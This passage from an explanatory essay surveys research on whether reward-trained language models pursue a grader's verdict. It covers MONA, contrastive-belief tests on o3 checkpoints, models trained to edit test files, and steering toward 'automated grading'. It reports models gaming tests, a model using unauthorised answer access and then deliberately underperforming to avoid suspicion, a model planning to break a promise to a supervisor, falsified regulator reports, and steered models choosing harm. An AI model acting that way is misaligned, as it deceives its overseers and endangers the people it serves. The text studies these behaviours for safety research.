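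But the operator's understanding limits the agent. In chess, it would make the moves he thinks are good. He might also rate an action highly because he misunderstood it, so an agent that compares thousands of actions could still find one that fools him. Christiano proposed applying approval to the agent's internal steps as well, since no operator would approve of a search for his own blind spots. This would require control over how a network searches, which ratings of its finished answers don't provide.

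Farquhar and colleagues turned part of this idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its immediate reward and for the rewards that follow. Their method, MONA, leaves out the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval.

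One experiment with MONA used a language model that wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, the model was not rewarded for writing easy tests that helped its code pass later. The measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

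MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, such as weakening a test and then exploiting it. It doesn't help when a single action fools the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. One confident reply was enough to harm the man with the blood-pressure tablets. MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced the move that baffled experts when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

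The most natural remedy for uninformed raters is to show them what happened, but this also conflicts with protection against tricks that take several steps. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the result a frozen copy of the model reached from each rewritten application. The model went back to conveying nationality through its tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer beforehand, not on its results. For the medical chatbot, that would mean rating its advice without the follow-up calls. The calls would reveal the man's stroke, but rating with them would also reward the chatbot for influencing what users say in them.

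## Do reward-trained models pursue the fact or the grader's verdict?

To find out whether the medical chatbot aims at users' health or at the raters' approval, a researcher needs cases where the two goals lead to different advice. She can create them by changing what the chatbot believes about its raters, then check whether its advice changes too. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates the safety of AI models, ran this kind of experiment on models that write code. In the OpenAI training run they studied, the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed its grader wanted.

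### Models that mention their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns its reward through narrow habits is not seeking reward in this sense.

Some models mention graders in the reasoning they write before answering. In one test, a user asked a late version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt contained a stray block of data in which a "grader" rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case reported by Anthropic, in which one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because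 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model evidently represented both how good its work was and how it would look to an observer.

Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of o3 from different stages of training reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, they took such an action without writing about the grader. A model can also mention a grader and then ignore it. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would have acted differently if it had believed something else about its grader.

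### Teaching a model what its grader likes

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what the grader prefers would be to state the grader's preferences in the prompt. But the model may not believe an odd claim, or it may recognise the claim as part of a test. One model sided with users over the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward that. Its choice alone would suggest that it preferred the users to the grader.

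Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the model with invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues had done to implant a false oven temperature. The beliefs concerned three matters of programming style with no right answer: whether to build a list in a single expression (a comprehension) or step by step in a loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors and carry on or stop at the first one.

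Some documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, described which style OpenAI's automatic grader preferred. Others described the style preferred by people who use coding assistants, by OpenAI's leadership, or under a fictional EU law. The law was a control, because it should matter least to a model writing code. Each set contained about 4,600 documents. They described only these preferences and never showed an AI model following them, since the model under test might have copied such an example even if the grader's preferences had no influence on it.

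### Why one belief was not enough

In early experiments, the researchers taught each model only one party's preference. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to please users.

The researchers noticed this when they tested models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Behaviour changed by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test couldn't identify which party a model was trying to please. Højmark and colleagues note that *Auditing Language Models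 for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used similar documents to teach models what reward models prefer, and that the models then behaved accordingly. Belief transfer makes such a change in behaviour hard to interpret when nothing else is known about a model's aims.

It could also mislead someone who tested the medical chatbot this way. Suppose documents described raters who give top marks to replies that tell people they can stop taking their blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot might infer that stopping is safe and change its advice out of concern for users' health.

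The solution was to put two parties in conflict. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers a style *f* and the users prefer the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If *p*₁ is how often the first copy uses *f*, and *p*₂ is how often the second copy does, then

grader gap = p₁ − p₂.

If the first copy writes comprehensions 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users instead has a negative gap, and one that follows neither has a gap of zero.

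Percentages make some changes look too small. A model that already writes comprehensions 98 percent of the time cannot rise by more than two points, however eager it is to please. The researchers therefore mostly reported the gap in log-odds,

log-odds gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)].

Rises from 50 to 80 percent and from 98 to 99.5 percent both multiply the odds by about four, so each counts as about 1.4 in natural log-odds.

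The conflict rules out belief transfer only if the model remembers both preferences. In one published transcript, o3 recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership wanted double ones. A model that remembers only the grader's preference might still assume that it is serving everyone. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happened. They also report, however, that models seldom recalled the documents in some kinds of task.

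### Models with known targets

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models whose aims they knew. To make these, they gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tasks in a workspace whose files recorded conflicting wishes, and instructed it to serve one party. They kept the attempts in which it did, removed the instruction, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim. Training on the results produced one model that pleased the grader, one that pleased users and one that pleased the leadership.

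On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the training than to the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved it towards users, but not always far enough.

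That explanation is plausible, but it means a positive gap is weak evidence about any single model. The documents about the grader might simply be more convincing than those about users. A change in the gap during training is better evidence, because every version of the model learns from the same documents.

### Four stages of o3

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints of o3, which are versions of the model OpenAI saved during a training run that aimed only to make it more capable and included no safety training. They used 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

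Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over the users, the leadership and EU law grew in each case from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so training seems to have made the model more responsive to its grader in particular rather than to authorities in general.

The increase was clearest on short problems and on a task that involved a promise. On ordinary programming exercises and tasks with a moral dilemma, the evidence was mixed, and some gaps may have shrunk. The researchers don't know why. The model may seek reward less in those tasks, or it may fail to recall the documents.

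Later checkpoints might also learn more from the documents, or have more chances to recall them because they reason for longer. The flat gaps between the other parties are only partial evidence against these explanations, because a model with no preference between users and the leadership would have a gap near zero however well it remembered what each wanted. Højmark and colleagues examined the explanations separately and concluded that none adequately explained the increase.

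### A promise to a supervisor

Because a preference about quotation marks is harmless, the researchers ran the same kind of test on honesty, using documents about agents that could finish a task only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.

They then gave the model a programming task that required a file-editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. It could succeed only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, with log-odds gaps calculated from the published percentages.

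| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about two at the early checkpoint and nearly 70 at the late one. The pattern was similar in another task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

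The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate, probably because both discussed honesty and so brought it to mind.

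This can mislead anyone who tests a model's honesty. A developer who tested the late checkpoint while it believed that honesty earned reward would see it keep its promise 91 percent of the time, and could easily conclude that it valued honesty. But the same model would break most of its promises if it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

In one transcript, also hand-picked by the researchers, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task was impossible, and concluded that the tests would fail. It then planned to make the promise and break it, which it called "explicit deception". The model correctly represented that it would be breaking its word, but acted on the verdict it expected from the grader, much like the sales chatbots that Liang and colleagues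 studied.

### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two more open models for testing, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. It had trained both on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues compared each cheating model with its original version. The figures are percentage-point gaps in the grader's favour on short problems, for the choice between comprehensions and loops.

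| Model | Grader against users, before and after | Average over users, leadership and EU law, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 → 83 | 33 → 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 → 7 | 2 → 15 |

gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than a habit of editing test files, such as doing whatever the grader rewards. The habit alone cannot explain why a model would start to prefer the grader's favourite way of building a list, because the documents never mentioned test files and the cheating had nothing to do with style.

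Kimi K2.5 changed far less, and on the task with the promise its gaps were small or negative, with wide margins of error. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which have little relevance to a model from another company.

### The same test on Olmo 3

OpenAI has not released the o3 checkpoints, but Olmo 3, an open model, has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on these versions and found no such effect.

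The result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind produces measurable reward-seeking. It doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, because the two models and their training differ in many ways. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result would be hard to interpret. They had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model might mean only that training on the documents hadn't worked. The Olmo result would be more convincing if the same documents produced a large gap in a copy of Olmo trained to seek a favorable verdict from its grader.

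The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training therefore comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they compared only four parties, so an influence they didn't measure, such as OpenAI's written principles for its models, might affect behaviour more than the grader does.

### Grader awareness inside Claude

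Anthropic has looked for signs of the grader in its models' activations. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor applied to Claude Opus 4.8 found them in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, extends this work. It reports that the model's awareness of graders varied by type of coding task, increased during training, and was lower in settings that resembled real use.

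Linear probes also showed that the model distinguished between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders.

A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, just as a student can know that a computer marks the exam and still want to understand the subject. In their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues likewise treat Anthropic's findings as consistent with reward-seeking, but not as direct measurements of it.

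If a model becomes more aware of graders during training, that also doesn't prove the awareness helped it earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple simulated learner whose actions each had a hidden quality that determined their reward. Some actions also had a trait that didn't affect reward but tended to accompany high or low quality. Training made the trait more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality. If no action had the trait to begin with, training could not introduce it. Awareness of graders could similarly have spread because it accompanied something useful, such as careful reasoning about what a task requires.

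Steering provides better evidence, because it changes the representation and leaves the task alone. When Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against its representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training and its behaviour changed, including how it communicated in coding tasks. The representation therefore seems to have helped the model earn reward, although steering can also lower performance just by disturbing a network.

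Even if a model's concept of its grader does contribute to its answers, the contribution could be harmless. If a program will read only the last line of an answer, a model with that information will put its result there, which misleads nobody. The medical chatbot might use its information about raters to explain good advice more clearly or to make bad advice more reassuring. Steering against its concept of the raters would lower its ratings in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether the advice itself became better or worse for users.

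A model that thinks less about graders in real use than in training may be less inclined to deceive them there. But if it behaved well in training because it was thinking about graders, its good behaviour may not last. Højmark and colleagues emphasise this second possibility. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on simple habits in conversation.

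### A direction for "automated grading"

In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but the researchers added to one that a script would check the answer and to the other that a person would evaluate it. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, then steered the model by adding that direction to one layer while it worked.

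Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let a man die in a simulated scenario, and more inclined to seek power and kill in text adventures. Its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, became less accurate. In some cases the model had worked out the right answer but gave the misconception instead, reasoning that the question looked like trivia and that trivia tests often count a popular misconception as correct.

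In another test, each task came with a flawed rule for grading the answer. Steering the model towards the human evaluator made it more willing to give a good answer that would score badly under the rule. But the pattern was not consistent, because the same steering also made the model more sycophantic and made it cheat more often on a set of impossible programming tasks.

A reader of the study then commented that the prompts varied both who grades and what the grader looks for. A script usually checks whether an answer is correct, while a person judges its overall quality, so the direction might represent either difference or both. To separate them, the commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations of evaluator (machine or human) and standard (correctness or overall quality). The original direction was a fairly even mixture of the two. Its cosine similarity was 0.76 with the standard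 of grading and 0.66 with the type of evaluator, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular directions and 1 means identical ones.

The commenter removed what the two directions shared and steered with each separately. In the table, the number before each arrow is the result of steering towards a human evaluator or a standard of quality, and the number after it is the result of steering towards a machine or a standard of correctness. The third column measures how far the model favoured a flawed grading rule over a good answer.

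| Direction | Lets the man die | Favours the flawed rule | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 54% → 88% | 13 → 23 | 87.0% → 82.3% |
| Who grades | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 | 87.0% → 83.8% |
| What is graded | 56% → 78% | 18 → 15 | 84.8% → 84.2% |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 18 → 17 | 84.1% → 85.1% |

Violent choices varied with the grading standard, while exploiting the rule and giving false answers varied with the type of evaluator. These results come from weak steering. At three times the strength, even a random direction made the model leak information in another scenario 94 percent of the time with one sign and 48 percent with the other, so the results for violent and disloyal choices call for caution.

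The researchers had named their direction after the prompts they used to find it, just as a developer might name a direction "unharmed" after her raters' labels. The commenter needed prompts that had one of the two properties but not the other to discover that the name described only half of what the direction contained.

It is also unclear whether Qwen was thinking about a grader at all. The researchers' best guess is that it had learned a collection of bad habits that come out in situations resembling automatically graded training. They note that a wish for high scores wouldn't explain why the model let a man die, since there is no obvious reason a grading script would reward that. A commenter disagreed, saying that more capable models do reason about their graders, and cited the experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

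That experiment is harder to explain by habit. If a coding task only triggered fixed habits, both copies of o3 would have behaved the same way, because they received the same tasks. They behaved differently only because their documents attributed different preferences to the grader. It may be that a small model acts from habit and a larger one deliberately seeks reward.

### One grader, many kinds of task

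The o3 result fits Cotra's expectation that training would reinforce whatever earns reward, including attention to the grader. The choice of training tasks might affect what gets reinforced. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

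The amount of computing power matters because it limits how often a model can practise each way of earning a high score. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts, and each kind of task has its own high-scoring trick. If all the attempts involve one kind of task, the model can practise that task's trick 10,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, it can practise each trick only 100 times, but it can still practise working out what the grader wants 10,000 times, because that is useful in every attempt.

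In the simple model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training tasks can make up for a very low starting tendency to reason about reward. If this holds for real systems, a developer could not rule out reward-seeking just because a model hardly ever mentions graders before reinforcement learning. Adding varied tasks to stop a model from learning narrow tricks could then also strengthen a general focus on the grader. Testing this prediction properly would require training copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, with equal computing power, and measuring the grader gap in each.

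### From a grader's wishes to a feature for harm

When a model follows a grader's preferences, its behaviour depends on an appearance, but that appearance is the score from the grading process, not an observer's belief. A program that runs tests has no beliefs, and in the quotation-mark example there is no fact for the score to misrepresent. The promise task is closer to the medical example because it involves a real breach of trust, but the researchers again measured what the model did, not what its features represented.

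A chatbot that seeks good ratings may still use an accurate concept of the facts to predict them. The o3 results therefore do not show that a feature labelled "the user is unharmed" means "the user looks unharmed".

A researcher could investigate this by combining the two kinds of experiment. She would train two copies of the chatbot, each on a different set of documents about its raters and the hospital that runs it. In one set, the raters give top marks to replies that let people stop their tablets when they feel well, while the hospital wants users to see a doctor first. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. She would then ask both copies for advice on behalf of the man with the blood-pressure tablets. She would also have both copies read the same finished conversation, in which he is told to stop taking the tablets, and measure the "unharmed" feature in each.

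| | The feature is equally active in both copies | The feature is more active in the copy whose raters approve of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| **Both copies give the same advice** | Neither the advice nor the feature seems to depend on the raters' preferences. | The feature may track the raters' verdict, but the advice does not depend on it. |
| **Each copy gives the advice its raters prefer** | The chatbot pursues the verdict, and the feature may still be a state concept. | The feature is an appearance concept, or the documents have changed what the chatbot believes about the tablets. |

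Belief transfer also makes the last cell ambiguous. To resolve this, the researcher could ask each copy to predict the man's blood pressure and hospital bills for the next month. If the predictions match but the feature differs between the copies, then probably the documents have not changed what the chatbot believes about the tablets, and the feature tracks the raters' verdict. She would also have to use settled cases to check that her probe still works in both copies, because the extra training could change what it measures.
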